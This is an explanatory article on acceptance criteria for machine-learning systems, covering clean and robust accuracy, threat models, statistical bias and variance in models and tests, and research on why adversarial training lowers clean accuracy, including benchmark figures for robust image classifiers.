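# Accuracy, robustness, bias and variance in acceptance criteria for machine-learning systems

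## What an acceptance criterion tests

An acceptance criterion for a machine-learning system is a condition that the system must meet before deployment. People use it to decide whether a particular trained model passes or fails for a particular purpose. A clinic makes this decision when it considers software that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, and a carmaker makes it when it considers a camera system that detects pedestrians.

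Engineers have long set acceptance criteria for brakes and pressure valves. Setting them for a machine-learning model is harder because nobody writes down the rules the model follows. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and that these examples take the place of the written specification an ordinary component would have. Formal proofs of correct behaviour cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large networks. The decision to accept a model therefore rests mostly on tests in which developers run it on inputs with known answers, count the errors and compare the result with a limit. How much a pass shows about the model depends on which inputs they chose and what they counted as an error.

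### The parts of a criterion

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) defines each quantitative criterion as a triple: a data specification, which marks out the inputs that matter for the requirement; a measure of quality; and a threshold. The triple was designed for uncertainty estimators, the parts of a network that indicate how far to trust its output, but the form suits any property that developers can measure. In one example, a car may overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain of keeping at least a metre away. The data specification then calls for images that contain at least one cyclist at short range, mostly on city streets.

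The threshold sets how good a model must be to be accepted, and it varies widely with the use. Sicking and colleagues contrast a gambler, who can profit from a win rate of 50.1%, with a critical application, where 99.9% still leaves one situation in a thousand that needs a further safeguard. They also warn that one requirement may need several criteria, and that a model can satisfy the wording of a criterion while missing its purpose. To address this, they propose that experts from different fields write the criteria independently.

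The triple lacks a confidence level. Any test covers a finite number of inputs, so the measured figure will differ somewhat from the true one, and a criterion has to state how sure the developers must be that the true figure clears the threshold. The confidence required can decide whether a system passes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the study on which the US Food and Drug Administration based its authorisation of software for detecting diabetic eye disease. The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and set its thresholds in advance: sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) above 85%, and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears) above 82.5%. Measured specificity was 90.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.3% to 92.7%, entirely above the threshold. Measured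 sensitivity was 87.2%, with an interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The software met the study's endpoint, but it would have failed if the rule had required the whole sensitivity interval to lie above 85%.

An acceptance criterion specifies a measure, the data or conditions on which developers take it, a threshold and a required confidence. The acceptance test is the procedure for estimating the measure and deciding whether the system passes.

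The data specification has to cover the reference standard that defines the correct answers, as well as the inputs. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* gives results for a later diabetic-eye system against two reference standards, both from the same reading centre. Per-eye sensitivity was 97.3% against one standard and 79.6% against the other. A criterion of "sensitivity above 85%" therefore has to name the standard, because on these figures the system would pass against the first and fail against the second.

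Safety engineers also use the term "risk acceptance criteria". For automated driving, *Risk Management Core* (2023) defines these as criteria for when the risk from a whole system is no longer unreasonable. A model can meet its own acceptance criterion inside a vehicle that fails the risk acceptance criteria, and a mediocre model may be acceptable if the rest of the system catches its mistakes. Thresholds usually start at the system level, for instance as a maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians, and engineers must then work out what each model in the chain has to achieve. Sicking and colleagues call this step "inevitably qualitative", though it can still produce a number. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a safety objective for a system that has to confirm signs and derives a tolerable probability of about 0.124 that the learned detector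 misses one.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the threat model

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, so it measures performance under favorable conditions. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. They call these changes adversarial perturbations.

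A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the set of input changes the claim covers, with a limit on their size. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change in that set.

In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A limit of 8/255 allows an attacker to change each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may alter every pixel at once, each in a different direction. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, applies this limit to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The field settled on this limit because a change of this size should not alter the picture's true class.

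The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from that leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Out of 10,000 unaltered photographs, it would classify 9,360 correctly. An attack within the limit would alter 1,832 of those so that the model misclassifies them.

Even the lower figure may be too high. To compute robust accuracy exactly, a tester would have to rule out every permitted change, which is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Croce and colleagues instead run four attack programs in sequence and count an image as robust if all four fail. A stronger attack might succeed where these failed, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Certification methods, which prove that no permitted change can succeed, give an often very pessimistic lower bound.

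Robust accuracy also differs from stability. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) distinguishes the probability that a prediction is correct after a perturbation from the probability that it stays the same. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is completely stable but useless. Liu also distinguishes perturbations that preserve the true class from those that change it. If paint covers so much of a stop sign that no reader should be expected to recognise it, a criterion that still required the label "stop sign" would penalise a model for a correct answer.

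### Natural perturbations and changed populations

Noise, fog and blur also degrade inputs, but nobody selects them to cause an error. Testers usually average results over these natural perturbations. Croce and colleagues, for example, average accuracy on corrupted images over types of corruption and levels of severity. A good average in fog gives no assurance against an attacker and only limited assurance about fog, since a model can have a good mean over five levels of severity and still fail almost completely at the worst one.

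A change in the input population changes the mix of cases, even if no single input is altered or degraded. Suppose a diagnostic model gets 95% of common cases right and 70% of rare ones. Where nine patients in ten are common cases, its accuracy is 92.5%. In a clinic where half the patients are rare cases, its accuracy is 82.5%, even with equally sharp images. The National Academies describe this pattern in medical imaging, when a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients adopts a system trained on a university hospital's patients. They attribute it to statistical learning, which lowers the overall error rate by giving up some performance on rare cases to gain more on common ones. They list two further causes of mismatch between training and use: training data that cover parts of the intended conditions thinly, and training data that come from simulation.

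A system that is robust to one of these changes may not be robust to the others, so a criterion that requires "robustness" without naming the change does not specify what to test.

### Bias and variance, in the model and in the test

Statistical bias is error in the same direction each time, while variance is error that scatters. Both arise in two separate places, which are easy to confuse.

Take the model first. An obstacle stands 50 metres ahead of a car, and engineers train one design of distance estimator five times, each time on a fresh set of images. The five trained models put the obstacle at 46, 47, 45, 46 and 46 metres. They average 46, so the design has a bias of 4 metres at this point and very little variance. Five models of a rival design give 44, 56, 49, 53 and 48 metres. Their average is exactly 50, which means no bias, yet any one of them may be wrong by as much as 6 metres.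 Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs and training sets; model variance is how much the predictions change from one run or set to the next. (The formal decomposition comes later. Liu uses a related split, between the error that comes from choosing too limited a family of models and the error that comes from having too little training data.)

The acceptance test examines only the one trained model that goes into the car. If the engineers retrain the rival design next month, they get a new model whose performance is drawn from the same distribution, and it may fail the test that the earlier model passed.

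A test's results can be wrong because of variance or bias. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians across its operating conditions, the range of inputs and circumstances in which it is approved to run (standards call this the operational design domain). One test on 100 pedestrians might give 87%, a second 92%, and a third 91%. This scatter is test variance, and it shrinks as the test grows, from typically about 3 percentage points with 100 pedestrians to about 0.3 with 10,000. Now suppose that all the test images come from daylight, where the detector finds 96%. The results will cluster around 96%, and more daylight images will reduce the scatter but not the 6-point error, which is test bias. A robustness test with weak attacks is also biased, because it overstates robust accuracy however many images the testers use.

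The same gap in the data can weaken both a model and its test. If developers draw training and test images from a single collection with little fog, the model learns little about fog and the test doesn't reveal the weakness. Partly for this reason, the National Academies want a separate team to specify and collect the verification data. They acknowledge that even then, nobody can confirm before deployment that the novel inputs in a test resemble those the system will later receive.

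"Bias" has other meanings in the same literature. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias* uses "AI bias" for differences in performance between groups of patients by sex, race or ethnicity, and reports no significant differences. Liu calls a classifier biased when it favours one class. Unfairness and statistical bias can occur together, as when a model errs systematically for one group, but neither requires the other. For example, a distance estimator that reads 4 metres short for everybody is statistically biased but treats all groups alike. From here on, bias means systematic statistical error unless otherwise stated.

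### What a single accuracy threshold leaves out

A requirement such as "at least 95% accuracy" is easy to write and check, but it counts all errors equally, and the errors of a safety-relevant system are seldom equally serious. In the diabetic-eye trial, 23.8% of participants had the disease, so a program that reported no disease in anyone would have been 76.2% accurate while missing every case. Separate thresholds for sensitivity and specificity rule out such a program.

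Counting misses and false alarms separately helps, but one miss can matter far more than another. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car approaching an intersection while its perception system fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The system was scored with F1, a common measure that combines the share of detections that are real with the share of real objects detected. F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the system found most of the other vehicles. A score that weights each object by the likelihood and severity of a collision fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. The scene was constructed with simulated sensors, and *EPSM* reports that ordinary scores and safety agree in most scenarios. The example shows only that F1 can stay high when the system misses a dangerous vehicle, but that is enough to rule out F1 as the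 sole criterion.

Conditions matter as much as the kind of error. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, counted how many of the people in road images a research detector found, first across all images and then by weather and time of day.

| Condition | People present | People found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
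| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |

The overall figure is almost identical to the figure for clear days but does not reflect the one for fog at dawn or dusk, because those 22 people make up less than a thousandth of the total. If the detector had missed all of them, the overall share would have dropped by two hundredths of a percentage point, which is far too small to detect with any threshold. The National Academies conclude that requirements should specify much lower error rates for scenarios where an error does more harm, and that developers should verify accuracy throughout the operating conditions.

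The overall share is also based on far more evidence than the share for people in fog. It comes from nearly 25,000 people and is precise to within about a percentage point. The fog figure comes from only 22 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 45%. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. The measured share for that condition is therefore 0%, but one truck is too few to give a useful estimate. Herd and colleagues therefore state the uncertainty for each condition. Where it is large, as for people in fog at dawn or dusk, they would either keep the detector out of those conditions or collect and test more data from them before deployment.

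## Why training for robustness can lower clean accuracy

An acceptance criterion can set separate thresholds for clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Adversarial training, the most common way to raise robust accuracy, usually lowers clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters for setting the thresholds. If the cause lies in the data themselves, no model can meet both thresholds and somebody has to relax one. If it is a shortage of data or the training method, both thresholds can stay in place and the developers have to improve the model.

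### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the average loss small. The loss L(x, y; θ) measures how far the output of a network with parameters θ is from the correct label y on input x. Adversarial training swaps each input for the worst version of it that the threat model allows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the problem as

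minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where Δ is the set of permitted changes, for example all changes that move no pixel value by more than 8. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the change that does most harm to the current network. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, to choose parameters that keep even that harm small.

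Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so developers approximate it with a procedure called projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, the program does the following:

1. It adds a small random change, within the limit, to every image.
2. It computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. It moves every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
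4. It pulls back any value that has gone past the limit.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, often ten times.
6. It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and goes on to the next batch.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use a step size that comes to 2 when a pixel value can change by at most 8 and there are ten steps. A pixel value that starts at 120 can then reach 128 in four steps. Repeating the steps makes the method slow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

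The loss of clean accuracy is puzzling because the altered images keep their correct labels. Developers routinely add flipped or brightened copies of images to a training set, which tends to raise clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can also raise it when training examples are few, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the full training set, however, clean accuracy fell below that of a standard model, and it fell further as larger alterations were allowed.

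They also tested whether the networks did worse only because all their training images had been altered. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, their standard model had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and their adversarially trained model 79.6%. When they left half of every batch unaltered, clean accuracy rose to 84.7% but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%, so the trade-off remained.

### Features that predict well but are easy to alter

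In this literature, a feature is any quantity computed from the input that helps predict the label. Tsipras and colleagues argue that standard models get much of their accuracy from features that an attacker can easily alter, and that robust models have to do without them. They use an artificial data set simple enough to analyse by hand to prove that this can make the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness unavoidable.

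The data have two equally likely classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so a standard model will rely on it.

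Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η. The attacker shifts each weak feature towards the wrong class, which moves their average from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. A classifier that uses this average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

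The theorem shows that no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, even if it combines both sources of information. To prove this, let u be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature disagrees. Agreement has probability p, so the clean error is pu + (1 − p)v. Suppose this is at most δ.

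After the attack, the weak features of an input look exactly as they would if the input came from the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature agrees with its label is therefore indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature disagrees. The classifier gives the attacked input its correct label only when it would give the unaltered one a wrong label, which has probability v. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input with a disagreeing strong feature right with probability u. Robust accuracy is thus at most pv + (1 − p)u. Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pv + p²u/(1 − p), which is at least as large whenever p is 0.5 or more. It follows that

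robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 1%) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the cap is also 95%, and the classifier based on the strong feature reaches it.

The theorem applies to every classifier, including one built with complete knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot help. But it holds only if p is at least 0.5 and below 1, and the attack limit is at least 2η. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy under attack. A small change in the limit can also decide whether there is a serious conflict. If the limit were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the attacker could only pull the average down from 0.03 to 0.02, and the classifier that uses the average would still be right 97.7% of the time.

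Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real images satisfy these conditions by training simple linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. They then trained classifiers on only the most predictive pixels and obtained robustness without adversarial training. As they added less predictive pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, much as in the artificial data. Digits are an easy case, and these classifiers were far simpler than a modern network.

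Ilyas and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2019. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adopts their definition. A feature g is useful if the average of y·g(x) is at least some positive number ρ, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average is still at least ρ after an attacker has altered each input to make y·g(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

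Their best-known experiment used deliberately wrong labels. They altered a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, labelled it "cat", and trained a new network on many such pictures. To a person, nearly every label in this training set is wrong. The new network still classified unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must carry information that predicts the class. This is good evidence that non-robust features contribute to clean accuracy. It does not settle whether a network could reach the same accuracy from robust features alone. If it could, the loss of accuracy would be avoidable.

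### Robust error as natural error plus boundary error

Zhang and colleagues start from an identity. An input counts towards the robust error if some permitted change leads to a wrong answer. Either the classifier is already wrong about the unaltered input, or it is right but the input lies so close to the decision boundary, where the answer switches, that a permitted change can carry it across. The two cases do not overlap, so

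robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.32%, so most of its failures under attack are on images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

The identity holds for every classifier and does not imply a conflict, because a classifier could in principle have both errors at zero. It does suggest a way to control the balance. The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on it, TRADES, minimises the average of

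L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · the maximum over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second measures how far a permitted change can move the network's output f(x′) from its output on the original, f(x). Reducing this term pushes the boundary away from the data. The second term does not use the label y, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The loss in the min-max problem above instead compares the output on the altered image with the label.

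The weight 1/λ sets the price of instability. When it is close to zero, the method amounts to ordinary training. When it is very large, the cheapest solution is a network that gives the same answer to everything. Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a limit of about 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
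| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Giving up the first 4.3 points of clean accuracy raised robust accuracy by about 18 points, while giving up the next 5.3 points raised it by only 6. The robustness gained for each point of clean accuracy lost therefore depends heavily on where a developer starts. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier, as they suggest. These figures are for one method with one network and one amount of data, and another method or more data could do better on both measures.

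### Too few training examples

A classifier may need more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for two classes of inputs scattered around opposite centres. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. In one class, the means of these numbers follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and in the other class the signs are reversed. The noise in each number has a standard deviation of 4.

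One labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. The classifier uses the numbers in the example as weights, reversing their signs if the example comes from the negative class. It multiplies each number in a new input by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. For a new input of the positive class, the sum is about 10,000, give or take 1,700, so the prediction is almost always right.

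An attacker who may change each number by 0.5 can lower the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the weights. With weights from a single noisy example, that total is about 33,000, so the attacker can lower the sum by about 16,500, which reverses the answer. If the developer averages 16 examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The total falls to about 11,700, the attacker can lower the sum by about 5,800, and the answer doesn't change. In general, Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robust accuracy has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of input values, even where one example is enough for clean accuracy. Their lower bound holds for every learning algorithm.

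How much extra data a task needs depends on the kind of data. The same paper analyses inputs whose values are all either +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each value to +1 or −1, so one example again suffices for both accuracies. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. A rounding layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, which consists of colour photographs. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new ones. The need for extra data explains why robust accuracy is hard to get, but not why clean accuracy should fall.

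*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a perfect predictor exists and every added example has the correct answer, yet adding examples makes the learned predictor worse. Suppose the correct output is 4 times the first input plus 0 times the second, and the developer's existing data contain no information about either coefficient. The training method chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the data, a common simplification of how large networks behave, so it sets both to 0. The first coefficient is therefore too low by 4, and the second is correct.

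Now the developer adds one example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 4. The smallest coefficients that fit are 2 and 2, so each coefficient is wrong by 2. Whether this is an improvement depends on the inputs the predictor is used on. Suppose the two inputs vary independently around zero, with an average squared size of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The average squared error was 4² × 1 = 16 before the addition and is 2² × 1 + 2² × 10 = 44 after it. The error rose even though the example was correct, because the example made the first coefficient more accurate but introduced an error in the second, whose input is typically larger.

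The harm disappears if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the data are rich enough to determine all the coefficients. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore expect the conflict to shrink as the training set grows, and on CIFAR-10 they found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and standard training did shrink. This can be consistent with the finding that adversarial training helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, because the two results can hold over different ranges of training-set size. In theoretical work from 2020 that Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, Min and colleagues prove that for weak attacks the gap first widens and then narrows as data accumulate.

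If scarce data are the cause, more data should be a cure, even without labels. In robust self-training, developers first train a standard model, use it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then run adversarial training on everything together. For their linear setting, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never gives a larger clean error than standard training, given unlimited unlabelled inputs. They then tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and a limit of 8/255:

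| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Standard self-training with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |

The extra images restored 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, and they also raised robust accuracy. But they help a standard model too, and the fairer comparison, with standard self-training, leaves a gap of 4.6 points. The extra images therefore closed only part of the gap, at least with this quantity of data. By contrast, training against the worst of ten small rotations and shifts of the image raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

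The quality of the training examples may matter as well as their number. Lee and colleagues studied the training images that networks find hardest to fit, such as untypical or mislabelled ones, which lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 1 for a hard image and 5 for an easy one, and an attacker can lower any score by 0.5. With a common loss function, the size of the next parameter adjustment depends on the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong class. The attack raises that probability from 27% to 38% for the hard image but only from 0.7% to 1.1% for the easy one. Adversarial training therefore adjusts the parameters much more for hard images than for easy ones.

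In experiments on CIFAR-10, the networks eventually memorised the hardest training images, and robust accuracy on the test images began to fall at the same time. Removing the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images improved robustness. This finding qualifies the advice to use more training data, but it concerns robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy.

### Perturbations that change the correct answer

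So far the altered inputs have kept their labels. Liu calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the input's true class, as the paint on the stop sign does, and irrelevant if it doesn't. Suppose someone erases part of a handwritten 7 until it is plainly a 1. What Liu calls corrupted-instance accuracy counts only the answer "7" as correct, while error-region accuracy counts only "1". Testers nearly always use corrupted-instance accuracy because they have the original label and seldom know the new one.

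Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the conflict comes entirely from this way of scoring. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates in stripes whose width equals the attack limit. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time on both measures, and no classifier has a lower robust error. Scoring by robust error therefore ranks a useless classifier above a perfect one. More data or better training cannot help, and the remedy is to reduce the attack limit.

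The artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues are a less obvious case of the same thing. The attack moves each weak feature by only 0.06, far less than its noise, but 10,000 small shifts in the same direction add up. An observer who knew the exact distribution would judge, by odds of more than a million to one, that a typical attacked input belonged to the other class, which is why the cap applies to every classifier.

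Liu also gives a formula for perturbations of a fixed kind, such as sensor noise. If A is clean accuracy and S is the share of predictions that stay the same, accuracy on perturbed inputs is A(2S − 1) + (1 − S). When S is below one half, a model with higher clean accuracy has lower accuracy on perturbed inputs. With S at 40%, for example, raising clean accuracy from 70% to 90% lowers perturbed accuracy from 46% to 42%.

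The formula needs stronger assumptions than the chapter states. Liu gives it for any number of classes, provided that the true and predicted classes are evenly balanced. With two classes, a wrong answer that changes becomes right, so the formula holds if the noise changes right and wrong answers equally often. Balanced classes do not guarantee equal rates of change. If A and S are both 90%, the formula gives 82%, but the true figure is 100% if the noise changes only wrong answers and 80% if it changes only right ones. An attacker tries to change right answers, so the formula should not be used to predict robust accuracy.

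### Whether image classes lie too close together

The usual limits are meant to exclude relevant perturbations, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested whether they do. The paper measured the distances between images of different classes in standard collections and found the classes far enough apart that, within the usual limits, an altered image of one class never coincides with an altered image of another. One can therefore write down a rule that correctly labels each image and every permitted alteration of it, which gives the rule perfect clean and robust accuracy on those images.

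The standard image collections therefore do not resemble the stripes. When a robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies an unaltered test image, the reason cannot be that this image and one of another class could both be altered into the same picture, which would then need two different labels. Raghunathan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without measuring distances. They argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists because people can recognise these pictures before and after an imperceptible change. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people cannot see. This objection does not apply to the measured distances, which do not depend on human accuracy.

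Separation between the classes in a collection of images shows that an accurate and robust rule exists for those images, but a useful model also has to work on new ones. In high dimensions, the difference between these two requirements is large. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features each, any two inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Two opposing changes of 0.06 could close a gap of only 0.12, less than a thirtieth of that distance. The sample would therefore pass the separation test, yet 99% clean accuracy on new inputs would still limit robust accuracy to 19%. Natural images have far more structure than independent noise, so their separation may well be better evidence, but distances within a sample cannot prove that the underlying classes are separate.

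The measurements also apply only to the datasets and perturbation limits tested. With a larger limit, or with labels that depend on fine detail, perturbations that change the correct answer may be common. An acceptance criterion for a new application would need its own check that the permitted changes preserve the correct answer.

### Why training may miss a classifier that exists

If an accurate and robust classifier does exist for photographs, a shortage of data is one reason training fails to find it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another reason, that the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Features therefore share neurons, which is called superposition. They interfere little on ordinary inputs, which activate only a few features at a time. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that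 the interference adds up to a large false signal.

In tests on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Interference between features was about twice as strong in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. The evidence for a full-sized image classifier was only indirect, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there. A second network, trained to reconstruct the classifier's internal signals from a few active features at a time, did this better for robust classifiers, as one would expect if they contained less superposition.

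Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy because it leaves the network room for fewer features. Gorton and Lewis propose this as an explanation, not a measured result. If they are right, a larger network should lose less clean accuracy, and the size of the loss would depend on how large a network the developer can afford.

Clean accuracy may also fall because adversarial training changes more of the network than robustness requires. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) measured how strongly adversarial training acted on each parameter of an image classifier pretrained on a large general dataset. The top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total. They then ran adversarial training on only roughly that 5%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was close to or higher than with full adversarial training. On one of the networks, clean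 accuracy was 3.0 points higher and robust accuracy 2.8 points higher than with LoRA, a popular method that instead trains a small set of added parameters.

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a small part of the network, and that training only this part reduces the trade-off with clean accuracy. But when they set the selected 5% of parameters to zero in an adversarially trained model, clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 29.8%, while robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7%. Setting a random 5% to zero lowered robust accuracy by only about 4 points and clean accuracy by about 3. The parameters that matter most for robustness are therefore also important for ordinary inputs, and adversarial training cannot adjust them for one purpose without affecting the other.

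## How much clean accuracy robust models give up

The loss of clean accuracy is easy to calculate with a standard model for comparison, but papers on robustness seldom include one. They compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by 2 points or 10. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* makes the comparison with standard models for 186 models listed on RobustBench.

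### The average gap under four threat models

The 186 models are grouped by dataset and attack limit. Two of the four groups use CIFAR-10. A third uses CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs in 100 classes, and the fourth uses ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In three groups, the limit applies to each pixel value separately and is 8/255 for the CIFAR images and 4/255 for ImageNet.

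The second CIFAR-10 group limits the total change to an image instead. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed 0.5. An attacker can change a single value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by only about 2.3 each on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of several standard models from each robust model's clean accuracy. The best and median standard models come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. The last column compares each robust model with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture.

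| Images and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |

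On CIFAR-10, the gap is larger under the stricter limit of 8/255. It is larger still on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but only 500 per class instead of 5,000. This is consistent with the argument that robustness needs more examples, although CIFAR-100 is also harder for standard models.

The averages include models from as early as 2018, and the newer ones do better. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the ten most robust models average 5.9 points below the best standard model in clean accuracy, about half the gap for the whole group. The gap for the ten most robust models is 13.1 points on ImageNet and still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100.

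In the CIFAR-10 group, a small network trained to be provably robust loses the most clean accuracy. It reaches 44.73%, almost 55 points below the best standard model. RobustBench lists it as provably robust on 32.24% of test images, and attacks reduce its robust accuracy only to 32.64%. The proven and attack-based figures are rarely this close, but the clean accuracy is too low for most applications.

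### How the baseline changes the gap

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its accuracy loss depends on which standard model it is compared with.

| Standard model used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | −5.9 |
| Median on Papers with Code | 98.90% | −5.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, published accuracy | 96.00% | −2.4 |
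| WideResNet-40-8, used in place of larger networks | 95.34% | −1.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed by RobustBench | 94.78% | −1.2 |

A network's name gives its depth and width, so a WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. The networks in the third and fifth rows have the same architecture but differ by 1.2 points, presumably because different people trained them in different ways.

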